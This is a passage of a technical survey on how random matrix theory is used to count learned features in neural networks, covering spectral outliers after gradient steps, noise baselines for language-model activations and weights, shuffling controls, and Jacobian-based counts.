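| Linear | 10 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| Linear | Unlimited | 2.37 | 0.70 |
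| Even | 1 | 2.37 | 0 |

For the even label, inputs on opposite sides of zero cancel in the average that defines β, leaving only chance correlations. The outlier is exactly as large as the one from a linear label with unlimited data, but its direction is unrelated to the target. Random labels would produce the same outlier. An eigenvalue that leaves the bulk is evidence that training changed the weights, but researchers have to examine the eigenvector, preferably on new data, to tell whether the network learned anything useful.

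The results so far concern weights. Ba and colleagues show that the expected covariance of the activations has a matching outlier if the activation function is odd (σ(−z) = −σ(z)) and the step size stays fixed as the network grows. They conjecture that the kernel measured on a finite sample also has this outlier, and their simulations support this. With steps of this size, the trained activations still behave like noisy linear functions of the input, and no readout from them can do better than the best linear model.

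### Several outliers from one direction

Moniri and colleagues let the step size grow with the sample size n as n^α, and find that α determines how many outliers appear in the spectrum of the table of activations.

The step shifts the input of neuron i by an amount proportional to ηaᵢ(x · β). A nonlinear activation function turns this shift into a series of powers: x · β, its square, its cube and so on. Each power adds one rank-one matrix to the activations. The output weights aᵢ are small, about 1/√N, so higher powers start out much weaker. Relative to the bulk, the kth power has a size of about

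n^(kα − (k−1)/2),

which grows with n only if α > (k − 1)/(2k). This gives the following counts when every power has a nonzero coefficient.

| Exponent α | Outliers | Functions they represent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | x · β |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 | x · β and its square |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 | Powers up to the cube |
| 3/8 to 2/5 | 4 | Powers up to the fourth |

The number of outliers grows without limit as α approaches 1/2. Moniri and colleagues also prove that the top eigenvectors span the same space as the listed powers. They simulated a network with 500 neurons and 1,000 inputs of 300 dimensions each, using a step size of n^0.29, or about 7.4. Two outliers appeared, one aligned with x · β and the other with its square.

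Whether two is the right count depends on the definition of a feature, because the network has learned two functions of a single direction in the input.

In this theory, the target's shape doesn't affect the number of outliers. Moniri and colleagues compared a linear target plus noise with a target that had both a linear and a quadratic part. With step-size exponents below 1/4, the network's error fell equally on both targets. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the two errors separated as the network began to learn the quadratic part. Their theorem predicts a second outlier for both targets in this range, although it helps the network predict only when the target has a quadratic part. Changing the step size while holding the data fixed would show how the number of outliers depends on it, and would be an easy check on any count.

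The activation function matters too, because each power is multiplied by a coefficient from the function's own expansion. Tanh has no squared term, so the formula gives it one outlier where a shifted ReLU has two. (The exponents describe a limit, and at a single sample size a step of 7.4 could equally be a constant times a smaller power of n. The table therefore can't predict the count for one particular network.)

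*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) models the network after a large gradient step as a random layer with a spike added. A larger spike makes it easier for the network to express nonlinear functions of the spike's direction, which leads to smaller test errors.

Training can also add a feature without adding an outlier. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) analyses the conjugate kernel of a ReLU network. Before training, the kernel's top eigenfunction is the length of the input, with an eigenvalue of about 0.16. Every linear function of a d-dimensional input has an eigenvalue of 1/(4d), which is about 0.0008 when d is 300.

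After a large gradient step, the spike adds B/(4d) to the eigenvalue of the linear function along the target direction, where B is the spike's strength and d is the number of dimensions. With B = 1, that eigenvalue roughly doubles, while the spike adds nothing to the eigenvalues of linear functions at right angles to the target. The network also becomes more sensitive to a quadratic function of the target direction, but this function mixes into the existing top eigenfunction. For B = 1 and d = 300, the top eigenvalue rises by only about 0.3%. In simulations by Lobo and colleagues, the top eigenvector's alignment with the quadratic function grew with B and stayed near zero in the untrained kernel. Comparing only the number of outliers before and after training would miss this quadratic feature.

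### Outliers that match the labels

In the examples above, most of the helpful outliers follow the linear part of the target. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that no linear function can predict. In the XOR problem, the inputs form four clusters at the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same label, so no straight line separates the two labels.

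Cranston and colleagues replace the usual linear approximation of the conjugate kernel with a quadratic one. They find sharp transitions, like the BBP transition, at which outliers aligned with the XOR labels emerge. The transitions depend on the sample size, the strength of the clusters relative to the noise, the activation function and whether the features are pretrained.

The activation function matters because of symmetry. If the square is centred at zero, reversing an input moves it to the opposite corner, so its label stays the same. With tanh neurons and no bias terms, reversing an input also reverses the sign of all its activations and of its entry in every eigenvector. Because an input and its reverse are equally likely, the sign of each entry is independent of the label, so the eigenvector's overlap with the labels is no better than chance, even with more data or clearer clusters.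 The activation function needs an even part, which ReLU has.

Sample size, cluster strength and the activation function don't depend on learned weights, so an outlier that matches the labels can come from clear clusters in the data rather than from training. The untrained-network control can be used to distinguish the two causes.

### When the count equals the number of classes

For networks trained to the end with regularisation, a different rule can determine the number of large eigenvalues. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (Li and Huang, 2026) analyses a network that computes C outputs, such as one score per class, as linear combinations of its final features. The training loss penalises the size of both the features and the output weights.

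Let Φ be the matrix with one column of features for each input, W the output weights, R the remaining prediction errors and s the penalty on the features. Training comes to rest when the pull of the errors balances the penalty:

sΦ = WᵀRᵀ.

The matrix W has only C rows, so the right-hand side has rank at most C. The kernel therefore has at most C nonzero eigenvalues, no matter how many neurons the layer has. The argument works for any convex loss.

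Li and Huang connect this result to neural collapse, in which the activations for all inputs in a class converge late in training. If they converge completely, the C classes become C points, which span at most C dimensions, or C − 1 after the overall average is subtracted.

In this setting the gap gives an exact count of the remaining dimensions, but that count reflects the number of classes. Suppose a network distinguishes ten kinds of animal by their fur, wings, beaks and dozens of other properties. Its last layer would end up with at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, even though earlier layers might represent all of those properties. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so the bound is usually larger than the layer's width and does not limit the count.

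The model is also idealised because it lets training adjust each input's features freely, without the constraints of the layers that compute them. Fan and Wang's trained network had a single output, so the bound allows only one nonzero eigenvalue, but its kernel still had a broad bulk of eigenvalues.

### Regularisation as a cut-off

Regularisation can also reduce the count below the number of classes. With squared loss, output weights that adapt quickly and a kernel whose eigenvectors match the patterns in the labels, each kernel eigenvalue k follows its own equation:

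dk/dt = 2rkm/(r + k)² − 2sk.

Here m is the strength of the pattern, r is the penalty on the output weights and s is again the penalty on the features. The first term strengthens features that reduce the error, and the second shrinks all features at the same rate. An eigenvalue that starts above zero settles at

k = √(rm/s) − r if m > rs, and at 0 otherwise.

If each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the patterns are the classes and m is the number of training examples in a class. The table gives the final eigenvalues for four classes of different sizes.

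| Examples in the class | Both penalties 5 | Both penalties 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.6 | 21.6 |
| 500 | 17.4 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 0 |

On the same data, doubling the penalties raises the cut-off from 25 examples to 100 and lowers the count from four to three.

This is one of the few settings where the absence of further large eigenvalues means that the final features contain nothing else, because the eigenvalues below the cut-off are exactly zero. Elsewhere, a noise bulk can obscure weak spikes. The count is right for the trained network but not for the task, which still has four classes. Li and Huang caution that their exact formula does not literally describe some practical networks, including those with cross-entropy loss, batch normalisation or attention. In their simplified model of self-supervised learning, which has no class labels, the kernel keeps many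 nonzero eigenvalues.

### How much data each direction needs

Sample size affects the count as well, and Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, predict by how much. They replace ordinary training with a simpler procedure called Neural LoFi. For each layer, it computes the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ yⱼ zⱼzⱼᵀ,

where zⱼ is the current representation of input j and yⱼ its label, centred at zero. The procedure keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, passes the inputs' components along them through a random nonlinear layer, and repeats the process. Weighting by the label favours directions that help to predict it over directions that merely have high variance.

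A direction becomes learnable when its true correlation with the label, q, exceeds the correlations that arise by chance in a sample of n examples. The chance correlations are roughly proportional to √(D/n), where D is the effective dimension, a measure of how many directions remain after the procedure has removed the stronger ones. So the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to D/q². This resembles the earlier rule for a spike, n > d/θ², with the effective dimension in place of the number of variables.

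Dandi and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task whose hidden features they had planted. As the sample size passed the predicted scale, the leading eigenvalues separated from the bulk, the recovered representation began to match the planted one, and the prediction error dropped.

They then used CIFAR-10, with labels that distinguished animals from vehicles. For a three-layer version of the procedure, they estimated eigenvectors from 100 random subsets of the images and compared each one with a reference eigenvector computed from 60,000 images. Each eigenvector's overlap with its reference rose sharply near the sample size the theory predicted for it.

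The reference uses all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, so it includes every subset, and the overlap must reach 1 when the subset is the whole collection. The evidence for the theory is that the overlaps for different eigenvectors rise at different sample sizes, each near the size predicted for it. This supports reading the number of stable eigenvectors as the number of directions that a given amount of data can reveal.

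The experiment tested Neural LoFi rather than a network trained in the usual way. To compare the two, Dandi and colleagues trained a four-layer network by gradient descent, one layer at a time. As each layer trained, its top eight directions moved towards those selected by Neural LoFi, while the layers already trained changed little. When they trained all the layers together, this clear layer-by-layer pattern disappeared.

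Keeping only some of the available directions sometimes gave better predictions than keeping all of them. In the fully connected version, the best number of directions to keep rose or stayed level as the sample grew, because more data made weaker directions reliable.

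## Which noise baseline suits a language model's activations and weights?

Fan and Wang could calculate the spectrum of an untrained network because its weights were random and its layers were simple. Nobody has a comparable formula for a language model processing text, so researchers have mostly used the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes independent noise of equal variance. Activations and weights differ from such noise in several ways, each of which can change the estimated number of features.

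### The law applied to activations

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Marchenko-Pastur law to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. As a model generates text, the method collects the activations for the most recent tokens (words or word pieces) and computes their spectrum. It summarises each spectrum in 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratio of the first to the second, and the distance between the spectrum and the law. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled answers, then uses the sequence of summaries to flag hallucinations.

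The best version of the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen factual one 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. This validates the detector but not the noise baseline, because the detector only needs the two kinds of answer to differ in their distance from a fixed curve. They could differ even if the curve fit neither of them.

Ettori and colleagues argue that the law fits because normalisation layers centre the activations and equalise their variance, and because training leaves the dimensions only weakly correlated. But layer normalisation rescales each token's activations separately, giving them mean 0 and variance 1 across the neurons. Across tokens, one neuron can still vary a hundred times as much as another, and two neurons can still rise and fall together.

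The windows are also very short. Ettori reports results for windows of 30 tokens, while a layer of LLaMa 7B has 4,096 neurons, so the ratio of neurons to tokens is about 137. If the law held, the 30 nonzero eigenvalues would all lie between 114 and 161 times the noise variance, and a feature would need an excess variance of almost 12 times the noise variance to stand out. A single window therefore provides little evidence of how many features the layer has.

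*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) treats outlier eigenvalues as carriers of causal information and uses them to compress networks. The method discards the directions below the noise edge, then retrains the smaller network to imitate the larger one. This removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, an early language model from Google, while its average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8%. This is weak evidence that the discarded directions were noise, because retraining could have restored whatever the network lost. The edge also depends on the choice of noise variance, which Ettori sets at a quantile of the observed eigenvalues. The best trade-off was near the median.

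Other recent studies summarise the spectrum without a noise baseline. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) treat every token in a batch as an independent sample and compute, among other measures, the participation ratio (Σλ)²/Σ(λ²). This ratio equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. They found that the nonlinearity in GPT-2's feed-forward layers raises it by spreading variance over more directions. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used the same measure to compare eight models. Qwen-3B had a much lower ratio than Mistral-7B, although the two scored about equally on a set of reasoning tasks.

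The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread, not the number of features. In the five-feature layer from the comparison of counting rules, the true covariance matrix has a participation ratio of 287 because all 495 noise directions contribute to it.

### What happens to the edge with more tokens

The table gives the law's predictions, in units of the noise variance, for a layer of 4,096 neurons as the number of tokens grows.

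| Tokens | Noise edge | Smallest detectable excess variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.69 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.04 | 0.02 |

With ten million tokens, the edge lies only 4% above the noise variance. If the neurons are independent but half have variance 0.9 and half 1.1, the layer has no shared directions, yet about 2,048 eigenvalues lie near 1.1 and count as outliers. With 100,000 tokens, most of those eigenvalues would fall below the edge.

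More data makes the test better at rejecting the assumption that the neurons are identical and independent, which nobody believed anyway. A language model's activations also contain no noise in the usual sense, because the same text produces the same activations each time, apart from rounding. The variance in both the bulk and the outliers therefore comes from the input, and "noise" can only mean variation that the researcher has decided not to count.

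Real neurons can differ in variance by far more than 10%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that variance in some language models is concentrated along a few directions because of outlier dimensions with very large activations, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If one neuron in a layer of 4,096 held 1% of the total variance, its variance would be about 41 times the average, enough to produce an outlier eigenvalue even if the neuron were independent of all the others.

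Rescaling each neuron to variance 1 solves this problem. Parallel analysis also solves it, because shuffling preserves each neuron's variance. Neither method solves the problems described below.

### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

Dependence between samples can create structure that looks meaningful. The clearest example is the random walk, a sequence in which each point equals the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated its principal components when the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps. The kth component holds a share of the variance equal to

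6 / (π²k²).

The first component therefore holds about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, so the first eigenvalue is four times the second. This gap appears even when the walk's steps are equally likely in every direction. The walk's position along each component follows a cosine curve over time, and plotting two components against each other gives a smooth looping figure. In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched the theory.

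Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied the path of a network's parameters during training because other researchers had noticed that most of the path's variance lies in two components. They found that the components' variances for ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled those of a random walk with drift. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a similar danger in brain recordings, where components that look simple and intuitive can mislead.

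Activations usually drift less than a random walk, but they can resemble a milder process that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed, in which each point is a fraction of the previous one plus a random step. If that fraction is 0.9 and there are many more dimensions than steps, the largest eigenvalue in a long window is about 361 times the smallest. The ratio for 30 independent tokens in the LLaMa layer was 1.4.

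Recording more tokens reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Suppose each of 4,096 independent neurons follows this process over ten million tokens. The noise edge is then about 13% above the noise variance, instead of the 4% predicted by the plain law. A researcher who used the plain law would count more than 1,000 noise eigenvalues as outliers.

### Two thresholds for a signal in text

Texts also reuse the same tokens. Seddik (2026) uses random matrix theory in *How Does Attention Help?* to show that this reuse can hide a signal no matter how many texts a researcher collects.

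Seddik's model has a vocabulary of V tokens, each with a fixed vector of d numbers. Half of these vectors are a signal vector μ plus noise, and the other half are −μ plus noise. Each text contributes one vector, a weighted average of its tokens' vectors. The averaging weights represent attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different positions. A researcher computes the covariance matrix over N texts and tries to recover the direction of μ from its top eigenvector.

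Each token's noise is part of its vector, so the noise recurs whenever the token does and extra texts don't average it away. Let δ = d/V, let γ = d/N, and let ρ be the variance of the signal in the averaged vectors divided by the variance of the noise in one direction. The signal then has to pass two thresholds:

1. With unlimited texts, the true covariance matrix has an outlier only if ρ > δ + √δ. Below this *population threshold*, the noise in the vocabulary hides the signal.
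2. With N texts, sampling noise spreads the spectrum further. Solving Seddik's equations gives a *sampling threshold* of ρ > δ + x, where x is the positive solution of x³ = (δ + γ + δγ)x + 2δγ.

The table gives the thresholds for 500 dimensions and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

| Texts | Threshold under the plain law | Threshold with a fixed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.78 |
| 2,500 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
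| 10,000 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.21 |

A signal with ρ = 1 passes the plain threshold in every row but would stay invisible with any number of texts. A signal with ρ = 1.6 is invisible with 1,000 texts but visible with 2,500.

Attention can help by putting more weight on the positions that carry the signal. Suppose each text has 20 tokens, the first five always share the same sign of μ, and the other signs are independent. Averaging all 20 equally gives a ρ of twice the squared length of μ, while averaging only the first five gives five times that. If the squared length is 0.5, equal weights give ρ = 1, below the population threshold, and the better weights give ρ = 2.5, which passes both thresholds even with 1,000 texts. (Real attention weights depend on the text, whereas Seddik's are the same for every text.)

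Larger vocabularies reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens. With those sizes, the noise edge in Seddik's model never falls below 1.26 times the noise variance, however many texts are used, while the plain law gives 1.02 times that variance for ten million texts.

### Extreme values and massive activations

The Marchenko-Pastur edge also depends on very large values being rare enough not to matter. Kurtosis, a common measure of how often they occur, is 3 for a Gaussian variable. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares six architectures and reports that the average kurtosis of activations is two to three times lower in models with a simpler, linear form of attention.

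High kurtosis alone does not move the edge in the limit, as long as the fourth moment is finite. With 4,096 neurons and ten million tokens, a single value would have to be about 450 standard deviations from its mean to create an outlier eigenvalue. A recurring value can be much smaller and still create one. If one neuron has an unusual value on the first token of every 1,000-token text, 4.5 standard deviations is enough.

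*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) described a few activations in language models that are far larger than the rest and stay nearly constant through most of the layers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced them in Qwen3-4B to a single layer, where the first token's activations become hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. After that layer, the first token's activation vector is almost the same whatever the text.

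Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that such a token forces a gap. The top component holds at least M/(M + R) of the total, where M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. In a text of 1,000 tokens where the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this share is at least 99.9%. Subtracting the average activation doesn't remove the gap, because the large vector belongs to only one of the 1,000 tokens.

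An intervention in Llama 3 8B confirmed the cause. Removing what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token kept the entropy of the spectrum at 0.4 to 0.5, instead of letting it fall to 0.02. This entropy is low when a few directions dominate. The attention heads also stopped concentrating on the first token. The model therefore uses the dominant direction, which is not an accident of sampling. But this direction mostly records that a token comes first, and its eigenvalue makes everything else in the layer look negligible.

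The choice of tokens may determine whether this gap appears. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that some models need only one or two components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in their middle layers, while others need hundreds. It lists Llama 3 8B among the models without massive activations, with a maximum activation of 30 to 40 in the final layers, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large first-token activations in almost all of that model's layers. A likely explanation is that only one of the two datasets included the special token that marks the start of a text. Computing the spectrum with and without first tokens would show whether this is right.

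*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links other dominant dimensions, the outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models, to a default preference for frequent words. Deleting every dominant dimension as an artefact would therefore remove something the model uses.

Parallel analysis handles these dimensions poorly. If the massive value is in one neuron, the procedure can stop at a count of zero, as it did for the strong feature stored in a single neuron.

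### Spectra with no gap

The eigenvalues that remain after removing the dominant directions often decay smoothly. *Spectral Lens* (2026) fits a power law to the activation spectra of language models, with the jth eigenvalue proportional to j^(−α). The fitted α depends on which part of the spectrum is used. For larger models, the study uses a part further down the spectrum, on the reasoning that these models have learned more directions, so the boundary between learned and unresolved directions should come later. The study assumes this boundary rather than inferring it from the fit.

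A power law has no natural cut-off, and the count depends heavily on how the researcher estimates the noise. Suppose a layer has 4,096 eigenvalues, the jth equal to 1/j, and the researcher has ten million tokens. Using the average eigenvalue as the noise variance gives 442 outliers, while using the median gives about 1,967. The largest gap, whether measured as a difference or a ratio, comes after the first eigenvalue.

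Word frequencies can produce a power-law spectrum without any learned categories. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) models the eigenvalues of the embedding covariance as following the token probabilities, which fall off as a power law. The paper treats only the tail of the spectrum as white noise.

Random layers also preserve the spectrum's shape. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette and Xiao (2026) passed data with a power-law spectrum through random weights and a polynomial activation function. They proved that, over a broad range of the output spectrum, the eigenvalues decay with the same exponent as the input's, up to logarithmic factors. An untrained copy of a model run on the same text may therefore have a similar slope, so a smooth slope in the trained model is weak evidence of learning.

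The top of such a spectrum is also probably the wrong place to look for concepts. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that, across 17 language models, concept directions are less concentrated in the top eigenvectors than random baselines are. The result held for nearly every model under eight ways of computing the covariance matrix. A cutoff that kept only the top directions would lose much of what defines these concepts.

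### Weight matrices and the median

Weights don't depend on a choice of text, and before training a weight matrix usually consists of independent random numbers, so the law might seem to suit weights better than activations. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) applied the law to 11 trained models. They computed the singular values of the four weight matrices in each attention layer (query, key, value and output), squared them, and counted the squares above a noise edge.

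To set the edge, they estimated the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. This estimate is too low. For a square matrix of pure noise, it gives about a third of the true variance, because most of the squared singular values are small and a few are large. The standard formula then puts the edge at twice the median instead of about 6.1 times the median.

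The table compares some of their average counts per layer with what the same calculation would give for pure noise.

| Matrix | Singular values | Outliers reported | Outliers in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, query | 768 | 275 | 241 |
| BERT-base, output | 768 | 261 | 241 |
| Llama 2 7B, query | 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,287 |
| Llama 2 7B, value | 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,287 |
| Llama 3 8B, key | 1,024 | 341 | 138 |
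| Llama 3 8B, value | 1,024 | 219 | 138 |

Most of the outliers in the square matrices would appear without any training. The mistake also affects a comparison between models. When several attention heads share the same keys and values, the value matrices are smaller and no longer square. Dewage and colleagues note that these matrices also have far fewer outliers, and suggest that they store information more diffusely. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the count fell by a factor of 6, but in pure noise matrices of the same sizes it would fall by a factor of 9.

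Their interventions are more informative than the counts. Setting all 112,458 outliers in Mistral-7B to zero reduced its accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test, from 81% to 26%, which is about chance. Removing as many singular values from below the edge as there were outliers reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 76% to 71%. This comparison uses two different models and matches the number of values removed but not their size. The outliers hold most of the total squared weight, so removing them changes the matrices much more.

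The values below the edge were not noise either. In Llama 3 8B, removing 7,013 of them from the value matrices, or about 219 per layer, lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66% to 25%, which is again the level of guessing. Dewage and colleagues call their split a signal/noise "proxy", and these results support their statement that the bulk contains learned structure.

### Outliers that survive shuffling

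A researcher can avoid relying on the theoretical edge by shuffling a weight matrix's entries and recomputing the spectrum. Shuffling keeps the values but randomizes their positions. If an outlier disappears, it depended on how the weights were arranged, for instance on a pattern shared by many rows. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, studied the outliers that remain.

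A small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for up to ten million steps first memorised the digits, then generalised to new ones, and much later lost much of that ability while still fitting its training data. In its first layer, the shuffled spectrum matched the Marchenko-Pastur law during the first two phases and had no outliers. After the collapse, the largest distance between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions rose from 0.012 to 0.304, and nine outliers appeared. A transformer trained on modular addition and a GPT-2-style model showed the same sequence.

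Prakash and Martin call these outliers correlation traps, a name already used in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). But an outlier that survives random shuffling must come from the values of the entries, because shuffling destroys the correlations between them. In a 200 × 200 matrix, the size of this network's middle layer, one weight about 14 standard deviations from zero is enough to create an outlier. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found isolated large weights, such as −1.61 and +2.56, in a network that had collapsed in this way.

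Prakash and Martin tested simpler explanations for the outliers at one late checkpoint, where layers had an average of 38.2. Subtracting each layer's average weight left 36.4, so a shifted mean was not the cause. Zeroing the largest weights, one for each outlier, left 22.8. They conclude that the outliers are more complex than a single large weight. That is fair, but a network with many large weights would give the same result, because the large weights that remain can still produce outliers.

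Some of these outliers affect the network's behaviour. Removing them one at a time sometimes increased the error on new data, sometimes decreased it, and sometimes made no difference. When Prakash and Martin kept training the network while removing the outliers, its accuracy on new data rose from 50.3% to 64.5%. It reached 58.9% when they reduced the largest weights instead, and 50.8% when they trained without either change. They also found many such outliers in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but nobody has yet tested their effect there.

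A weight matrix's own shuffled copies are a better baseline for counting learned directions than the theoretical edge, because using the edge would include a few isolated large weights in the count. But shuffling also evens out differences in weight size between rows and between columns. In Llama 2 7B, Dewage and colleagues found one input dimension whose query weights were unusually large in all 32 layers. A column like that can produce an outlier that vanishes after shuffling, even if its weights are otherwise random.

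### Choosing between the baselines

Each baseline preserves some properties of the data and destroys others, and an outlier is evidence only for the properties destroyed. None of the baselines above preserves the dependence between tokens without also preserving what the model has learned. To build one that does, a researcher can cut the data into texts of equal length and take each neuron's whole sequence of activations from a different, randomly chosen text. Each neuron then keeps its values, their order and any effect of position, but the neurons no longer respond to the same text.

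| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | What an outlier shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchenko-Pastur law | The size of the matrix and one noise variance | Everything else | At least one assumption fails |
| Each neuron's values shuffled across tokens | Each neuron's distribution | Links between neurons and the order of tokens | Neurons vary together, or tokens are dependent |
| Each neuron's sequence taken from a different text | Each neuron's distribution, token order and position effects | Links between neurons that depend on the text | Neurons respond together to the text |
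| Untrained network on the same text | The architecture, the text and its repeated tokens | Everything learned | Training changed the spectrum |
| Shuffled weights | The set of weight values | Their arrangement | The arrangement matters, including unusually large rows or columns |

For activations, swapping sequences between texts is the best of these tests for shared directions, and comparison with an untrained network is the best test of whether training produced them. They work well together because each catches something the other misses. Swapping sequences doesn't preserve the repeated token vectors in Seddik's model, so their noise would be mistaken for shared structure. An untrained network also has repeated tokens, but it lacks the massive activations that develop during training, so their direction would appear to be learned. The first tokens should be removed before either test.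 Otherwise, their very large eigenvalue would appear in both the real and the swapped data, and a rule that stops at the first failure would return zero.

### A testing procedure

A count is more credible if the researcher sets up the test so that it could fail:

1. **Fix the rule beforehand.** The layer, the texts, the scaling of the neurons, the baseline and the cutoff should all be settled before anyone looks at the spectrum. In the power-law example, choosing between the average and the median changed the count from 442 to 1,967, so a researcher who chose afterwards could get almost any number in between.
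2. **Vary the sample size.** The number of texts matters more than the number of tokens, because tokens within a text are dependent. A count of real features should rise as weaker ones become detectable and then level off. If it keeps rising with every increase in data, the baseline is probably wrong.
3. **Repeat the analysis on held-out texts.** The count can stay the same while the directions change, so the eigenvectors need checking too. A direction found in one set of texts should also have high variance in another. Two random sets of k directions in d dimensions overlap by k/d on average, which gives a minimum for comparison.
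4. **Train the network again from other seeds.** The number of features may vary between runs, as the number of key frequencies did in Lin's transformers. The rule should follow such changes where the features are known.
5. **Intervene on the directions.** Changing the activations along each direction shows whether the model uses it. The control should be a change of the same size along random directions, since removing a large component does more damage than removing a small one. The same test should cover directions *below* the cutoff. If changing those also alters the model's output, as removing the small singular values did in Llama 3, then the count is at most a lower bound.

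## What does a gap in a Jacobian's spectrum count?

A gap in a Jacobian's spectrum separates directions that strongly affect the output from directions that barely do, because the Jacobian's entries are derivatives of the output. The Jacobian therefore comes closer to showing which directions the model uses than an activation spectrum does, since an activation spectrum shows only how much activations vary along each direction. Finding out whether the model uses a direction takes an intervention.

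Researchers compute three matrices from these derivatives. The *Jacobian at one input*, J(x), has a row for each output and a column for each input coordinate. Its singular values are the factors by which the network stretches small changes around x. A *layer-to-layer Jacobian* has the same form, but its inputs and outputs are the activations of neighbouring layers. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over many inputs. (Derivatives with respect to parameters enter through the eNTK.)

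If a network has one output, J(x) is a single row and has at most one nonzero singular value, whatever the network has learned. The average of J(x) over inputs is still a single row, and averaging can also cancel real effects. For example, the derivative of x₁² is 2x₁, which averages to zero when x₁ has mean zero. The AGOP averages the squared derivative instead, which gives 4 if x₁ also has variance 1.

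### When the count is exact

Suppose the output depends on the input only through r linear combinations of its coordinates, f(x) = g(Ux), where U has r independent rows.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is Uᵀ∇g(Ux), so every gradient is a combination of the rows of U.
2. The AGOP is therefore Uᵀ E[∇g ∇gᵀ] U, which has at most r nonzero eigenvalues.
3. It has exactly r unless g is insensitive to some combination of its r arguments. The nonzero eigenvalues count the input directions that the output depends on.

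The function f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃ has 100 independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁, 1, 0, …, 0), so its AGOP has three eigenvalues of 1 followed by 97 zeros. The gap after the third eigenvalue gives the exact number of input directions that affect the function, but the function could equally be described as the sum of two features, the product x₁x₂ and the single input x₃.

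Suppose a layer contains a hundred different ReLU units that all read only x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each unit responds to a different pattern, and the output adds up the units' activations with different weights. The AGOP still has at most three nonzero eigenvalues, because every gradient lies in the same three-dimensional space. The eigenvalue count can also be too high. If the output is the sum of the squares of ten inputs, it depends on one property, the length of the vector they form, but the AGOP has ten equal eigenvalues.

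An eigenvalue of exactly zero in a sample AGOP is weaker evidence than one in the true AGOP. The function x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 4) depends on two directions, but if x₂ is a standard Gaussian variable, it exceeds 4 for only about one input in 32,000. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 97% chance of containing no such input, in which case the sample AGOP's second eigenvalue is exactly zero.

Gradients also measure sensitivity to input changes that never occur in the data. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the output x₁ − x₂ is always zero, but its AGOP still has an eigenvalue of 2.

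### Active subspaces

Engineers use the AGOP to simplify simulations with many inputs, and they call the span of its top eigenvectors the active subspace. A simulation gives gradients without random noise, unlike a regression on noisy data, so relatively few samples can be enough. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* suggests αk log(m) gradients for estimating the first k eigenvalues with m inputs, where α is between 2 and 10. For eight eigenvalues and 100 inputs, that is 74 to 368 gradients.

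The same study recommends checking the gap with a bootstrap. The analyst redraws the gradients with replacement at least 100 times, recomputes the eigenvalues each time and plots an interval for each eigenvalue. A gap between neighbouring intervals is better evidence than a gap between two estimates. But the bootstrap reuses the original sample, so it cannot reveal regions that the sample missed. If no sampled input had x₂ above 4, every redrawn sample would also give a second eigenvalue of zero.

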